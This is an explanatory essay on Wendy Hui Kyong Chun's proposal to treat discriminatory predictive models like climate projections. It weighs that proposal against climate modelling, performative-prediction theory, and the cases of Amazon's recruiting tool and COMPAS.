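# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's proposal to read machine-learning predictions like climate models

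## What Chun proposes and how the idea developed

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun is a media scholar at Simon Fraser University in Canada, where she directs the Digital Democracies Institute. She studied engineering before earning a doctorate in English literature, and she writes about the older ideas of race, gender and community that digital technologies carry forward. One of her proposals concerns predictive models, which learn patterns from past cases and use them to score new ones, such as job applicants or defendants. Some models make discriminatory predictions, which reflect or repeat a group's unequal treatment. Companies tend to respond by correcting the model or withdrawing it. Chun suggests that people should instead read such a prediction like a climate projection, as a probable future that they ought to prevent.

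Chun puts the proposal most plainly in interviews. In *Reimagining Networks*, a May 2020 interview in The New Inquiry, Jorge Cotte asked her how the debate could move from reducing bias in algorithms to preventing what the algorithms predict. Chun replied that when climate models forecast catastrophe, nobody says "let's fix the model"; people say "let's fix the real-world problem." In *Uncovering the Humanities in Data Science*, a 2021 podcast from Brown University's Cogut Institute for the Humanities, she discussed a recruiting program that marked down women and that Amazon had scrapped. She asked why one should not "use these programs like global climate change models". She said those models show a probable future "not so that we'll blindly accept it, but so we'll change it."

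These remarks suggest two practical uses for a biased model. It can serve as a record of past discrimination, because it has learned from the decisions of the organisation that built it. Its forecast can also serve as a warning of what will follow if nobody changes those decisions. In the New Inquiry interview, Chun calls the work of making software less biased "certainly important", but she objects that it leaves alone the practices that produced the data. She would also redefine transparency. Following the researcher Momin Malik, she wants people to ask whether a model represents reality and to worry less about whether outsiders can follow its algorithm.

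### How the two kinds of model work

Developers train a predictive model on a large number of past cases whose outcomes they know, such as old job applications marked "hired" or "rejected". The program adjusts its internal weights until its scores fit those outcomes. The developers then validate the model by running it on known cases they kept out of the training and counting how often its scores agree with what happened. Good results on these unfamiliar cases suggest that the model has found a general pattern and has not simply memorised its examples.

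Many of the inputs are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something that can't be measured directly or that the developers have left out. For example, tree rings stand in for past temperature, and a postcode can stand in for race. Developers can introduce the second kind of proxy without meaning to. If they delete race from their data but keep addresses, schools and purchases, the program can recover much of what they deleted. In "Queerying Homophily" (2018), a chapter of *Pattern Discrimination*, Chun repeats a colleague's example of how much the category "buys organic bird feed" might reveal about a person's location, class and race. On the Brown podcast, she uses the phrase "hopeful ignorance" for the belief that a program cannot be racist if it is never given data on race.

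A global climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Its core equations describe the movement of air, water and heat, and scientists derive them largely from physical laws. Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so modellers divide the planet into a grid and time into short steps, and the computer calculates temperature, pressure and other quantities at each point and time step. If a model simulates the observed behaviour of the climate, modellers can run it forward to explore the future, as *A Question from the White House*, a chapter on climate modelling, explains. To do this they need a scenario, an assumed course of future emissions and policy. Physics Today's *Disillusionment with climate models* stresses how far projections depend on such assumptions about human behaviour. A projection is therefore conditional: if emissions follow this course,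 temperatures will probably rise by roughly this much. Governments can compare the same model's projections under different scenarios to see what they might gain by acting.

### The argument from validation

Chun starts with the records a program learns from. If a company has preferred men for years, being a man will correlate with being hired in its files, and a program that learns from them will pick up the preference. Chun's reasoning then turns to a less familiar point, the test that the program must pass after it has learned from the files.

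In the podcast interview *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun on Facebook ‘Friendship’ and Predicting the Future* (The Good Robot, 2022), Chun observes that developers who call a model predictive have tested it on past data, either from the same collection or from another one, so they have measured its ability to "predict the past, not the future". If the past was sexist, the test cases are sexist too, and such models will "only be validated as correct if they make sexist predictions". She sums up this standard as "truth equals repetition". She also makes this argument in her book *Discriminating Data*. According to the book's description in *“Discriminating Data” Book Discussion with Wendy Hui Kyong Chun* (Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy, 2021), algorithms that learn from discriminatory data "are only validated if they mirror this data".

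In an invented example, the test cases cover 500 men and 500 women with equal qualifications, and the company hired 200 of the men and 100 of the women. A model that copies the company's choices exactly is right 100 per cent of the time. Another model recommends 150 men and 150 women. It must disagree with the record about at least 50 men and at least 50 women, so it cannot score above 90 per cent and looks worse, even though it is even-handed. With records like these, a developer who goes by accuracy alone will favour the model that discriminates. Chun's "only" is still too strong, because a developer could accept the lower score or add a separate test for equal treatment.

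People then act on the scores. In the New Inquiry interview, Chun gives the example of a lender who estimates an applicant's risk from education, social networks and the behaviour of people who seem similar, and then refuses the loan or raises the interest rate. The refusal changes what the applicant can do next. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling because acting on it helps to bring about what it predicts. "Their predictions are correct because they program the future," Chun says of machine-learning programs, and she credits the point to earlier writers, among them Cathy O'Neil, Ruha Benjamin and Oscar Gandy. She claims only that such programs "often" put the future in place, and finding out how often would take evidence about particular programs.

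Chun therefore concludes that models that learn from a discriminatory record, pass their tests by matching that record, and then produce discriminatory scores are, by the standards of machine learning, "doing what they're supposed to do". In Chun's view, the fault lies in the society that produced the record, so repairing the program will not correct it. This conclusion is the reason for the comparison with climate models.

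The conclusion does not cover every biased result. Chun's list of discriminatory algorithms in "Queerying Homophily" includes both a hiring model and a Google photo application that labelled two Black people as gorillas. The photo application failed at its own task because the label was false, and better training data is an obvious remedy. The hiring model accurately reproduces a biased employer's decisions, so the climate reading fits it but helps little with the photo application.

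Chun thinks only some of the discrimination comes from the data. Much of her work concerns homophily, the assumption that similarity breeds connection, which underlies recommendation systems and social networks. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word in the 1940s while studying a housing project with Black and white residents. Chun says in the Good Robot interview that they set aside the answers of the Black residents and of the ambivalent white residents, who were the largest white group, and drew the pattern from the rest. They also had a word for connection across difference, heterophily, which network science largely dropped. A program that sorts people by similarity therefore relies on a simplified account of how people relate, whatever data it receives. For this reason Chun wants to change the models as well as the world, and in "Queerying Homophily" she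 asks for "new algorithms, new hypotheses, new grounding axioms".

### From climate politics to hiring software

The comparison began with Chun's work on climate change. *On Hypo-Real Models or Global Climate Change* (Chun 2015) asks why decades of scientific agreement on global warming had led to so little action. Chun was not convinced by the most common explanation, public doubt. She cited a 2013 poll in which 54 per cent of Americans either did not believe that humans were responsible for warming or were unsure, while 87 per cent supported federal limits on greenhouse gases from power plants and large industries. People were evidently willing to act without being certain. She thought that demanding certainty did more damage than uncertainty itself, because it meant waiting for scientific proof instead of making a political decision.

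She therefore needed to explain what a model is good for if it cannot supply proof. The philosopher Jean Baudrillard had described scientific models as "hyperreal", meaning that they take the place of the reality they once represented. Chun's alternative is the hypo-real model, a tool for forming hypotheses that is not meant to replace reality. Her main argument for treating climate models this way is that "if models work properly as evidence, they become unverifiable". Suppose a model projects severe warming. If people are persuaded and cut emissions, the warming does not happen, and nobody ever observes what the model projected. If they are not persuaded, the warming arrives and confirms the model, but too late for the confirmation to be of much use. Chun concludes that to wait for proof is to "give up on the future".

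This is right about complete verification, but much can still be partly checked. Chun opens the same essay with changes that climate scientists predicted decades before they occurred, including a run of record warm years and shrinking Arctic ice. A footnote describes hindcasting, in which modellers feed historical data into a model to see whether it reproduces the known past. Developers of predictive models do something similar in validation. When Chun says in the Good Robot interview that the point of climate models is "for them not to be validated", she is using "validated" in another sense, to mean that a forecast comes true. Her contrast holds for what people do with a forecast afterwards, since both groups test their models on past data.

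A harder problem is that successfully preventing a predicted harm looks the same as a prediction that was wrong from the start. One of Chun's own examples shows this. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had reported that growth in developed countries falls once public debt passes 90 per cent of national output. People who believed this pressed for austerity to keep the United States below that threshold. A team at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, later questioned the finding. If austerity had kept debt below 90 per cent, its supporters could have credited the warning whether or not it was sound. People therefore need independent grounds for trusting a model before they act on it, and the unverifiability argument cannot provide them. Chun answers that the stakes differ, because climate change, unlike a debt ratio, is extremely difficult to reverse.

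In the 2015 essay, Chun presents predictive models mainly as the opposite of climate models. She writes that companies that analyse customer data want to amplify people's existing habits and show little interest in prevention. She asks whether models could help "to produce the improbable rather than the probable". Her treatment of one commercial example already hints at the later proposal. The credit-rating company FICO had a score that used facts such as car ownership to predict whether patients would take their medicine. Enthusiasts for big data cited the score as proof that prediction doesn't require knowing causes. Chun took the correlation as a clue to causes. Drivers can get about more easily than people who depend on buses, and car ownership also indicates class. She later read a biased hiring model in a similar way, as evidence about the employer.

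Three years later, Chun devoted an essay to proxies, *On Patterns and Proxies, or the Perils of Reconstructing the Unknown* (2018). It goes through the dispute over the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and extended in 1999. The line runs fairly level for centuries and then turns sharply upward in the twentieth. Because thermometer records do not go back far enough, the three scientists relied on tree rings, ice cores, corals and lake sediments. Tree rings were by far the most plentiful and came mostly from mid-latitude continents, so counting every proxy equally would have given too little weight to the oceans, the tropics and the poles. To balance the evidence, they used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few independent patterns, ranked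 by how much of the variation each one explains. They calibrated the proxies against temperatures from 1902 to 1980 and then tested the reconstruction on measurements from before the twentieth century.

Critics objected to the use of proxies. Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas argued that nobody could legitimately combine such different indicators into one hemispheric figure, and Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick argued that the short calibration period would produce a hockey stick from any data. Chun finds both attacks deeply flawed. She notes that McIntyre and McKitrick had removed two thirds of the proxy data for the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and she credits a 2006 report from the US National Academy of Sciences with helping to silence the criticism. But she also writes that "proxies are not innocent, but neither are they inherently guilty." Credit scores and predictive policing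 also rely on proxies, in many cases harming people who are already worse off, and Karl Pearson, who developed principal component analysis, was a eugenicist.

The hockey stick removes a simple objection to the later proposal, that models that rely on proxies cannot be reliable. But it reconstructs the past and does not forecast, so it gives more support to treating a biased model as a record than as a warning. A trustworthy reconstruction also needs data to check it against, and Mann and his colleagues had thermometer readings to calibrate and check their proxies. Anyone who wants to use a hiring model as evidence of discrimination needs a comparable measure of how the employer treated equally qualified people, and the essay does not say where that would come from.

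"Queerying Homophily", published the same year, compares predictive models to climate models. Chun writes that predictions can be "self-canceling" as well as self-fulfilling, a distinction she takes from the forecaster Nate Silver. A self-canceling prediction, which other writers call self-defeating, fails to come true because people act to prevent it. Chun sees network predictions as usually self-fulfilling, and cites the Chicago police's list of people at risk of involvement in murder. But she argues that they could also "point to realities and futures to be rejected", as models of climate and population do. She calls the gap between a prediction and what happens "the space for political action and agency", and warns readers against taking "snide comfort" in predictions that miss, since merely enjoying the machine's mistake makes no use of that space.

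The chapter gave no example of a particular program that a reader might treat in this way. In the interviews of 2020 and 2021, Chun gave two: Amazon's recruiting tool and COMPAS, software that several US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On the Brown podcast, she presented the idea as one stage in the plan of her forthcoming book, after exposing how programs discriminate and questioning the assumptions behind them. At that stage, one would use discriminatory algorithms "a little perversely" and thank Amazon for spending so much money on documenting its own discrimination.

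*Discriminating Data* came out in November 2021. In the introduction, as quoted in Whitney Trettien's reading notes, *Chun 2021*, Chun accuses the large technology companies of "amplifying and automating—rather than acknowledging and repairing—the mistakes" of a discriminatory past. Correlation, according to the overview quoted in LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2021), helps to "close off the future by operationalizing probabilities". According to a review in the journal *Information & Culture*, the hopeful side of the book is its treatment of the past as a warning. In the review's example, an employer should use models to improve its hiring practices now and should not let them set the future. In the Good Robot interview a few months later, Chun called predictive models "probes" and warned that if society keeps producing the same sexist training data and applying the same logic to it,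 "we will have this sexist future."

Since then Chun has changed her vocabulary more than her diagnosis. Chun and Solomun (2023), in *Polarization as the Technological Goal*, describe social media platforms as "deep-fake versions of reality", using the term for fabricated video. Aksioma's *Could We Stop Reproducing a Deepfake Past?* (2024), a podcast episode with Chun, extends the term to the data behind policing and risk-assessment software. If the record of the past is itself a kind of fabrication, a model trained on it is less clearly evidence of what happened. The episode's description mentions self-fulfilling prophecies but not climate. Her announced talks for June 2025 were about techno-fascism and the politics of data loss. Chun took the word "deepfake" from generative AI, but her examples when she made the climate comparison were programs that score people.

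## Whether predictive models resemble climate models

Chun said on the podcast of the Cogut Institute for the Humanities that global climate models show "the most probable future based on the past". This describes a hiring program well but not a climate model, because climate scientists do not produce a projection by extending the temperature record.

### Causes and correlations

In a draft excerpt from his book *Computing the Climate*, the computer scientist Steve Easterbrook reports that he often meets scientists from other fields who think climate models extrapolate past trends. He separates models of phenomena, which capture causes and effects, from models of data, which describe patterns without explaining them. A bell curve, for example, fits the heights of a large group of people but doesn't explain why heights vary that way. Machine learning finds much more complicated patterns, but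 Easterbrook still counts its results as models of data. The core of a climate model, which uses physical laws, is a model of phenomena.

The difference matters most when conditions change. A trend is a good guide only while its causes stay the same. According to *The Climate Demon*, a book on the history and future of climate prediction, global warming is so unprecedented that there is too little observed data to train a model on it. A physical model can work without such data because the laws of physics will still hold in a warmer world.

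Climate models do use statistics to describe clouds and other processes that modellers understand less well. Easterbrook traces much of the uncertainty in projections to these statistical parts, and he adds that many improvements to the models came from replacing a statistical component with a causal one.

Because a climate model represents causes, modellers can change one of them and see what follows. They cannot run a controlled experiment on the only planet they have, so they run the simulation several times with different emissions. To find out how climate will change "as a result of what we do as humans" (Michalak and Platt, 2026), they usually choose from a standard set of scenarios called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Long Now Foundation's *exactitude in climate science* includes the criticism that these pathways cover only a narrow range of the ways society might change.

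A hiring or risk model usually has no equivalent of a climate model's scenarios. It gives one score per person and has no input for what the organisation might do differently. A developer can change "female" to "male" in an application and see whether the score changes. That test shows how the word affects the score, but not what would happen if the employer removed names from applications or retrained its interviewers. The developer would need data from employers that had tried those measures to find out.

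Developers can sometimes build in such an input. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, consider a bank that charges risky customers more interest and so makes them more likely to default. They suggest that the bank could predict the risk of default at each interest rate. The predictions would then be more like a set of climate scenarios, giving one applicant's risk at several rates. But banks already charge high rates to people they distrust, so past records alone would not separate the effect of the rate from the bank's reasons for charging it.

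Physical models also help scientists to explain the past. The philosopher Corey Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, gives a simplified account of how they divide observed warming among its causes. Each cause leaves its own pattern, or fingerprint. While the planet as a whole is warming, for instance, the upper atmosphere is cooling. Climate models supply the fingerprints, and a regression then estimates how much each one contributes to the observations:

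observed change = β₁ × fingerprint₁ + β₂ × fingerprint₂ + … + natural variability

In Dethier's example, a β of 0.95 for greenhouse gases would mean they caused 95 per cent of the warming. A hiring model has no equivalent of the fingerprints used to separate the causes of warming. If it scores women lower, the reason could be the recruiters, the wording of advertisements, referrals by existing staff or several of these together. This limits its use as a record of discrimination, because it can reveal a pattern but not the practice that produced it.

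In her 2015 essay on hypo-real models, Chun herself insisted on the need for theory. She discussed a study that compared tree growth in four tropical forests, two in Malaysia, one in Panama and one in Thailand, with sunlight, rainfall and minimum temperature. The researchers chose these factors based on plant physiology. In a note on the study, Chun wrote, "In order to create hypo-real models, theory is essential." She complained that big data is "not interested in causes but in proxies", and she thought that giving up on causality would foreclose the future.

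By that standard, a hiring model is not a hypo-real model until somebody adds a theory of why its correlations exist. Chun did this for the FICO score when she asked what car ownership had to do with taking medicine. Her later phrase "based on the past" leaves out this requirement, which is the main difference between the two kinds of model.

### Probabilities or possibilities

The words "most probable" raise a separate difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether climate models give probabilities at all. Scientists often combine the results of many models into a probability distribution over possible outcomes. In *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, Katzav, Thompson and colleagues argue against using such distributions for future climate, because the available models are not a random sample. Each is its builders' best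 guess, many share the same biases, and together they explore extreme outcomes too little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change allowed for this in its fifth assessment. It took the range that covered 90 per cent of the models' temperature results and judged it only "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66 per cent, that the actual temperature would fall within it. Katzav and colleagues would prefer scientists to set out which outcomes are possible, without attaching precise odds.

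Dethier replies that every scientific model simplifies and that many are informative anyway. He cites evidence that climate models from the 1970s onward predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well. He also argues that speaking only of possibilities makes the neglect of extremes worse. Even if the models were a well-behaved sample, scientists would need 14 of them to have an even chance of seeing an outcome with a true probability of 5 per cent. A list of the models' results would therefore probably leave out the dangerous cases.

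Dethier has the better argument for average global temperature, where there is a record to check, but the objection from Katzav and colleagues is stronger for the extremes. Chun could not get a "most probable future" even from Dethier's probabilities, because each projection depends on a scenario, and somebody would still have to estimate how likely that scenario is.

In *Seeing Truth with Wendy Chun* (University of Connecticut Humanities Institute, 2022), Chun said that climate models' predictions will "probably not be entirely correct", but denied that this makes them untrue. A possible catastrophe can justify action even when its exact odds are unknown, but an employer could reasonably ask for more than the possibility of discrimination before rebuilding its hiring process.

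### The reply from use

Chun's best defence is that her proposal concerns what people do with a prediction, regardless of how a program computes it. In her New Inquiry interview, she said the point of climate models is "to work to make sure their predictions don't come true". People could treat a hiring model the same way, even if it works differently from a climate model.

Medicine already uses predictions as warnings. As van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) note in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. The risk score can be purely statistical and still help doctors choose whom to treat, but they know that the drugs work from separate trials.

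Unlike a climate model, which partly shows what action would achieve, a predictive model needs a separate account of this. This is less of an obstacle in hiring, because the model predicts the employer's own decisions, which the employer can change directly even if it is unsure which practice is most to blame. A court that uses COMPAS is in a weaker position, because whether a defendant reoffends depends on work, housing, policing and much else that a judge does not control. The score therefore gives the court little idea of how to prevent reoffending.

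Reviews of *Discriminating Data* by Alexander Galloway and David Beer do not discuss the climate comparison. *Approximating Algorithms*, by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2022), is indirectly relevant. Hayles sets out seven partial solutions to the problems Chun describes, from eliminating bias to rethinking how humans and computational media live together. Some show the limits of others, but Hayles considers them all useful. This helpfully corrects Chun's choice between fixing the model and fixing the world, since an employer could treat its old model as a warning and still want a less biased one.

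### How a prediction changes its own evidence

Chun's contrast also depends on her claim that predictive models help to create the future they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this idea a general mathematical form, and computer scientists have developed the theory since. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because the speaker apologises by saying it.

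Standard machine learning assumes that a model has no effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for the model's internal settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once people use the model with those settings. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a case Z. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with cases Z drawn from D(θ*).

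A model is at a stable point when its developers put it to use, collect the resulting data, look for the model that best fits those data, and get the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare this to an echo chamber because the data at a stable point "do not refute" the model.

A simple case from Perdomo and colleagues shows how this can happen. Two groups differ in their chance of success, and a person's score also affects that chance. Suppose, for illustration, that without a model one group succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. A score above 50 per cent raises a group's success rate above this baseline by three tenths of the difference between the score and 50, and a score below 50 per cent lowers it by the same fraction. A model trained on the old data predicts 60 and 40, and its use changes the true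 rates to 63 and 37. When developers retrain it on the new data, it predicts 63 and 37, and the rates move to 63.9 and 36.1. With further retraining, the rates settle at about 64.3 and 35.7. The predictions then match the outcomes exactly, and the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to almost 29.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish this stable model from the performatively optimal one, which has the smallest error once its own effects are counted. In the same illustration, the optimal model predicts 75 and 25, and the true rates become 67.5 and 32.5. Its predictions are too extreme, but they push the two groups so far apart that outcomes are easier to guess, and its average squared error is lower than the stable model's. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to widen the gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way steering, as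 opposed to learning.

Later work suggests that stability is not rare. The 2020 theorem only guarantees that retraining will stabilize if fairly strict conditions hold, including that a small change in the model has a limited effect on the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of algorithms that keep updating as data arrive. The main condition is that, over time, their average loss becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the truth.

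These results support Chun's suspicion of accuracy, but her statement that predictions "are correct because they program the future" is too simple. In the lending example, the high interest rate makes customers default more often than the bank predicted, so the model is wrong at first and becomes accurate only if retraining stabilizes. If the bank refuses the loan, the customer cannot default on it, so nobody tests the prediction. Other predictions make themselves false, as when drivers crowd onto a road shown as clear on an app. The mathematics covers all these cases, but determining how strongly a particular program affects people requires evidence.

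The theory also limits Chun's argument that a persuasive warning cannot be verified. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that if outcomes respond continuously to a forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has reacted to it. For example, a firm might have a hiring gap of 15 points without a warning, and reduce it by half of whatever gap is forecast. A forecast of 15 would be wrong, because the gap would fall to 7.5, but a forecast of 10 would come true. A forecaster who understood how this firm responds could give a warning that was both effective and correct. Chun's argument does apply to a firm with the same initial gap that ignores a forecast of 5 points or less and removes the gap entirely if the forecast is higher. No forecast can come true in that case, because the firm's response jumps.

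Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) say in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that researchers on algorithmic fairness have been slow to take up these questions. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen propose that developers of the risk assessment tools used by courts should ensure that the tools predict only behaviour that does not depend on the prediction, and should answer for any harm if they do not ensure this. Their remedy is more cautious than Chun's. It tries to keep the prediction from influencing the outcome, whereas Chun wants people to use that influence for prevention.

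### Reading the error in a hiring forecast

An invented example shows how prevention would affect a hiring model's record. A firm receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women. It hires 30 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women, 450 people in all. A model trained on these decisions predicts the same rates for a similar group of applicants next year.

If recruiters follow the scores, they again hire 300 men and 150 women, and the model looks accurate. In an article on the ethics of prediction, King and Mertens write that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals". But the match between the predictions and the hires does not prove that the scores affected hiring, because the recruiters might have made the same choices without them.

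If the firm instead treats the forecast as a warning and hires 22.5 per cent of each group, it takes on 225 men and 225 women. The total is still 450, so anyone who checked only the total would miss that the forecast is now 7.5 points too high for men and 7.5 points too low for women.

Several causes would each produce the same 7.5-point errors by group. The firm may have prevented the discrimination, or the model may have learned from one unusual branch while the rest of the firm had always hired men and women equally. A new law or a shortage of applicants elsewhere could also have changed the recruiters' behaviour.

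Van Amsterdam and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in medicine. They describe a hospital that uses a model to give radiotherapy only to the cancer patients expected to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, which makes the model better at separating long survivors from short ones, so its improved performance is a sign of harm.

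A decline in performance is just as hard to interpret. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat patients at high risk, a decline means the treatment is helping. If they used to treat everybody and now treat only patients at high risk, the same decline means the patients they stopped treating are doing worse. These rules come from a simplified setting with two groups of patients and a uniform earlier policy, but they still show that accuracy is the wrong measure of success. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also notes that acting on a prediction can lower a model's measured performance.

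To tell whether the change prevented the predicted outcome or the prediction was wrong, the firm needs to know what would have happened without the change. It could introduce the new procedure in half of its departments, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. The table gives the hiring rates for men and women under each procedure.

| Old procedure | New procedure | Likely explanation |
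|---|---|---|
| 30% and 15% | 22.5% and 22.5% | The forecast was sound and the change prevented the gap |
| 22.5% and 22.5% | 22.5% and 22.5% | The forecast was wrong, or something else closed the gap everywhere |
| 30% and 15% | 30% and 15% | The forecast was sound and the change did not work |

The comparison would need enough departments to rule out chance, and applicants could fairly object if a firm knowingly kept a discriminatory procedure. A firm that meant to change every department could switch them in random order and compare those that had switched with those that had not. Where no such comparison is possible, researchers must use other methods of causal inference. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes statistical tests of this kind that Celestine Mendler-Dünner and co-authors developed to detect whether predictions affect outcomes.

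Climate scientists have no second planet to use as a control, but they can test a model separately from the emissions scenario it was given. If governments cut emissions and a projected temperature never arrives, scientists can still test a good part of the model by comparing the warming it predicted for a given rise in greenhouse gases with the warming that followed. According to Dethier, the models of the 1970s did well on this relationship. A hiring model with no input for the employer's policy has no such relationship to check, so the firm has to get its evidence from the departments.

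## Biased models as evidence of past discrimination

An employer that keeps a biased model as documentation has to know what data the model learned from, but not whether the model's forecasts would have come true. The data is hard to establish for both of Chun's examples, Amazon's recruiting tool and COMPAS, and easier for a health-care algorithm whose workings researchers were able to examine. None of these programs' investigators set out to test Chun's idea, and the best-known investigations appeared before she gave her examples in 2020.

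### Amazon's recruiting tool

The main source on the tool is a Reuters report by Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés that people, mostly men, had submitted to Amazon over ten years, and tracked about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges.

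Chun describes the training data differently. On the podcast of the Cogut Institute for the Humanities, she said "almost every hiring decision Amazon made" went into the model, and in her interview with The New Inquiry she said all of them did. Dastin mentions only the submitted résumés and doesn't say whether the models also had data on who got the job. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, interpreted the tool as searching for people who resembled Amazon's existing engineers.

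The penalty for "women's" means different things under these possibilities. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and it hires 10 per cent of each, 90 men and 10 women. A program that scores résumés by their similarity to those of the people hired may mark down the word "women's" because it is rare among them, even though the firm treated men and women alike. If a program instead compares the people hired with those rejected, the equal success rates of men and women give it no basis for penalising the word. The penalty therefore suggests that Amazon rejected women more often only if the models learned from rejections as well as hires. Even then, somebody would have to check that the women were as well qualified as the men.

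Dastin's sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and that the results were close to random. Such models can't closely reproduce how Amazon's recruiters chose unless the recruiters also chose almost at random. Amazon edited the models to be neutral towards the terms it had identified, so anyone using them as evidence would need the earlier versions. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

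Recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, according to Dastin's sources. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The star ratings therefore don't prove that the tool kept any particular woman from getting a job.

The models could help an investigator decide where to look. For instance, the penalty for the two women's colleges is a good reason to find out what happened when their graduates applied. The investigator would need Amazon's own files, which would show who applied, with what qualifications, and whom the company hired. Those files would be enough to test for discrimination, but without the model the investigator might not have thought to check those colleges.

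### COMPAS and the meaning of an arrest

In the New Inquiry interview, Chun said that COMPAS learned from data from the US penal system and that people should use it "as historical evidence that the system is biased". On the Cogut podcast, she added that such programs "were actually launched during the Obama administration as a way to counter racism". That date is wrong for COMPAS, which was developed before Barack Obama took office in 2009. Its developer, Northpointe, now called equivant, dates its first development to 1998 in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) and to 1996 in equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance gives 2004 in its *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*.

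The software's use did spread during Obama's presidency. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organisation ProPublica, reports that New York State began a pilot project in 2001, but Wisconsin adopted the software statewide in 2012. It also reports that Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, warned in 2014 that risk scores might worsen unjust disparities in the courts.

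For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters tested the software by matching the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records, using names and dates of birth. They counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them again within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. The table covers the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in their comparison of errors.

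| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in this sample. The mistake inflated the overall rearrest rates but did not affect the unequal error rates, which were ProPublica's main finding.

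Northpointe replied that its COMPAS test was unbiased because a higher-risk rating meant almost the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Other defenders of COMPAS pointed to calibration, which requires the chance of rearrest to be the same for both groups at each level of the score. In reply to the company, ProPublica accepted that the predictions were about equally reliable for both groups but objected that the mistakes fell mainly on Black defendants.

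Both sides calculated correctly. COMPAS rated 2,174 of the Black defendants as higher risk, including 805 who were not rearrested, or 45 per cent of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested. It rated 854 of the white defendants as higher risk, including 349 who were not rearrested, or 23 per cent of the 1,488 white defendants who were not rearrested. When one group has a higher rearrest rate, an imperfect test that is equally reliable for both groups will usually flag more of that group's members by mistake. The gap in errors therefore doesn't show by itself that COMPAS distorted its data, which leaves the question of why the rearrest rates differ.

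A rearrest rate combines two quantities:

share rearrested = share who reoffend × share of reoffenders whom police arrest

Suppose police rearrest 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another. This could happen if 40 per cent of each group reoffended and police caught three quarters of the reoffenders in the first group but half in the second. It could also happen if 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second reoffended and police caught half of the reoffenders in each. The arrest records are the same either way, and so is any model that learns from them. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson (2019), who likens prediction to a mirror, names these two possible sources of racial disparity in crime data, unequal law enforcement and unequal rates of offending. COMPAS's predictions can reflect the combined effect of both without showing how much each contributed.

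Arrests may not always exaggerate offending by Black people. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent crimes known to the police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Much of this difference arose because police forces that dealt with more Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that these forces may have put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, and that Black communities with a long experience of discrimination may have cooperated less with the police.

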